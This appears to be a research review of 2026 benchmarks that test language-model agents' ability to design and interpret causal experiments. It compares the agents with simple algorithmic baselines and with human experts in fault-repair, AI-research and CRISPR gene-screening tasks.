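The GPT-6 models nearly always found a relevant control, but in about half their investigations they never ran a working fix. Their failed answers usually lacked a second control or the right dose. Opus tested a relevant control in isolation less often than the GPT-6 models did, and more than half of its working fixes came with a wrong explanation. When agents had run a working fix, they recommended it 95% of the time.

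Showing agents the full conversation on every turn helped some models. Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, and Qwen3.8-27B's rose from 4% to 19%. Opus fixed 52% of systems instead of 39%, but explained hardly any more of them. Sol's acceptance rate did not change.

Doubling the budget to 30 experiments raised Opus's acceptance rate from 17% to 30%, and cutting the budget to eight lowered the share of systems Opus fixed from 39% to 26%. Some of these changes could be due to chance, since Sol's acceptance rate was 43%, 22% and 31% in three identical runs. Opus's and Astra's results varied less across repeated runs, so their gains are more convincing.

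### Ranking by correlation, then testing

Chen and colleagues also tried a short program with no language model:

1. Measure one batch of units as they run.
2. Rank every setting by how strongly it correlates with the outcome.
3. Test the top three, moving each one both up and down.
4. Try different doses of the best one or two.

This fixed 51% of the systems, while Astra fixed 53%. A program that ran a causal discovery algorithm fixed 46% by testing the settings that the algorithm linked directly to the outcome, and random experiments fixed 13%. On the larger set of 540 systems, the correlation program fixed 53% and Opus fixed 37%.

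The program uses correlation only to choose what to test. The researchers built the systems so that a fix chosen from correlations without testing would usually fail, but a cause whose setting varies between units usually still correlates somewhat with the outcome, even if confounding reverses the sign of the correlation. Testing in both directions corrects the sign and rules out settings that are merely confounded with the outcome, because changing them has no effect.

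The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents, because the program kept all its data in memory. Astra fixed 65% of the systems when it had the full conversation available. The program explained faults poorly and fixed none of the systems with two independent causes or opposite effects in subgroups. Still, an agent that costs far more to run should beat the program's four fixed steps by a wide margin on the other structures, and most of the twelve agents did not beat them.

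*Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) reports a similar result for learning whole graphs. The PC algorithm with a simple rule for choosing interventions scored 43 out of 100, compared with 32 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 23 for GPT-5.4 and 24 for random graphs. However, the researchers present these results more as a check on their benchmark than as an evaluation of the models.

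### Collecting evidence and interpreting it

An agent can fail because it runs the wrong experiments or because it misreads good ones. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates these two problems. Its agents had to find the direct causes of an outcome in systems with meaningless variable names and no hidden variables.

An agent can tell a direct effect from an indirect one by changing one variable while holding the others fixed. When Liu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the results of such controlled experiments, it found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 systems. It succeeded in only nine when given the same amount of data from experiments that let the other variables respond.

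When Sonnet had to collect the data itself, it rarely ran controlled experiments, and it ran none when it could see the whole graph and only had to estimate the size of each effect. Across 3,779 attempts by 13 models, the researchers traced 94.5% of the errors to missing or badly designed experiments. This breakdown probably understates problems of interpretation, because agents that skipped an experiment had no result to misread.

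Three models ran controlled experiments only after they were given a written five-step procedure. They then solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the systems. GPT-6 Astra solved all 15 without the procedure. Its weaker results in ACED-Repair are consistent with the harder setting, which adds hidden causes, selected records and doses that must be nearly right.

An agent can make good predictions even when it chooses its experiments poorly. In *CausaLab* (2026), Yang, Zhang and colleagues had agents study the properties of simulated crystals and then predict the resonance frequency of a new one. With six variables and only passive records, GPT-5.2 predicted the frequency correctly 92% of the time, but its causal graph scored 0.47 out of 1. When it could also intervene, its accuracy fell to 80% and its graph score rose to 0.80. The agent could see the new crystal's other properties, so it needed an equation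 for the frequency but didn't need to know how those properties affected one another.

Many agents also stopped too soon, leaving about half their interventions unused. Failed runs tended to end with a theory that contradicted the agent's own data. Having the agent check its theory against those data before answering raised accuracy from 48% to 60% on systems with four variables.

### Adults and models with the same machine

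*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people on a much smaller problem. A machine switches on when the right objects are on it. The learner has four objects and has to work out which ones matter, and whether any one of those is enough or they are all needed.

The "all" rule is harder because if the machine lights up with A and B on it, the cause could be A alone, B alone or the pair, and it takes further tests to tell which.

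Of 306 adults, a third chose their own tests, a third watched someone else's, and a third proposed tests but saw the results of another person's. Under the "all" rule, 69% of the first group identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the second and 12% of the third. People therefore benefited from seeing the results of tests they had chosen, but proposing tests without seeing their results did not help.

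Among adults who chose their own tests, 34 of 51 correctly identified both the objects and the "all" rule. GPT-5 did so in 22 of 24 trials, GPT-5 mini in 15, and the weakest of the six models in one. Successful adults used about 11 tests on average, and GPT-5 used about 10.

By these figures, GPT-5, which is well over a year old, did better than the average adult. Samiei and colleagues stress that the models fell short of the best people, but they defined the best people as those who made no mistakes, so no model could have beaten them on accuracy. The task is also small enough to solve without any strategy, since four objects allow only 16 combinations.

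### Experiments in AI research

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared models with specialists on the harder task of improving AI systems. In each of eight problems, such as choosing training data for a language model, the tested model only describes experiments and interprets their results. A second agent, the same in every run, writes the code and reports back. This separates the choice of experiments from programming skill.

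Each run has 40 hours on one graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model is twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

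The transcripts also show weaknesses in how Claude Fable 5.1 ran experiments. It rarely repeated one, so it could mistake noise for progress. The strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored improvements smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 also put several training runs into one experiment, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time.

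Jaffe and Sherburn checked 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly new component. The experts' submissions had none either, so this result doesn't show that the models were less inventive than the experts.

The problems are unusually convenient for experimenting because a fast, reliable score shows whether each change helped. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts', although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. The experts had not worked under that restriction. No one in the study had to decide which problems were worth solving. An agent can also raise a score without knowing why a change worked, whereas ACED-Repair requires an explanation.

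### Invented systems and familiar fields

Language models do well at AI research partly because their training data includes a great deal of writing about it. Most of the more efficient submissions combined published techniques. ACED-Repair assigns causal roles at random, so such knowledge is useless there.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (Edwards, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2026) used data from 20 real CRISPR screens, each of which had tested thousands of genes for an effect on some feature of a cell. In each of ten rounds, a model chose 100 genes and then learned which ones had an effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 4.71 times as many genes with an effect as random choice would, and 4.38 times as many when the researchers withheld the results.

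Most of Gemini's success therefore came from what it knew before the first experiment, which fits its failure in ACED-Repair. It may have read about some of the screens, which date from after 2021, since the model is much newer. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, found that older models relied even more on prior knowledge, as their choices hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the experimental results.

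Real problems usually lie between these extremes. A plant scientist would suspect irrigation before many other controls, so ACED-Repair probably understates how useful an agent could be in a real greenhouse. But background knowledge can also mislead, as it did when models judged a drink by its name, and it helps little with a fault nobody has described.

Edwards and colleagues combined the two sources of information by having a language model, Gemini, choose the genes for the first three rounds and a smaller network choose them after that. They had trained the network on 1,349 earlier screens to use results as they came in. Together, the two models found 5.67 times as many genes as random choice, compared with 4.71 for Gemini alone and 4.83 for the network alone.
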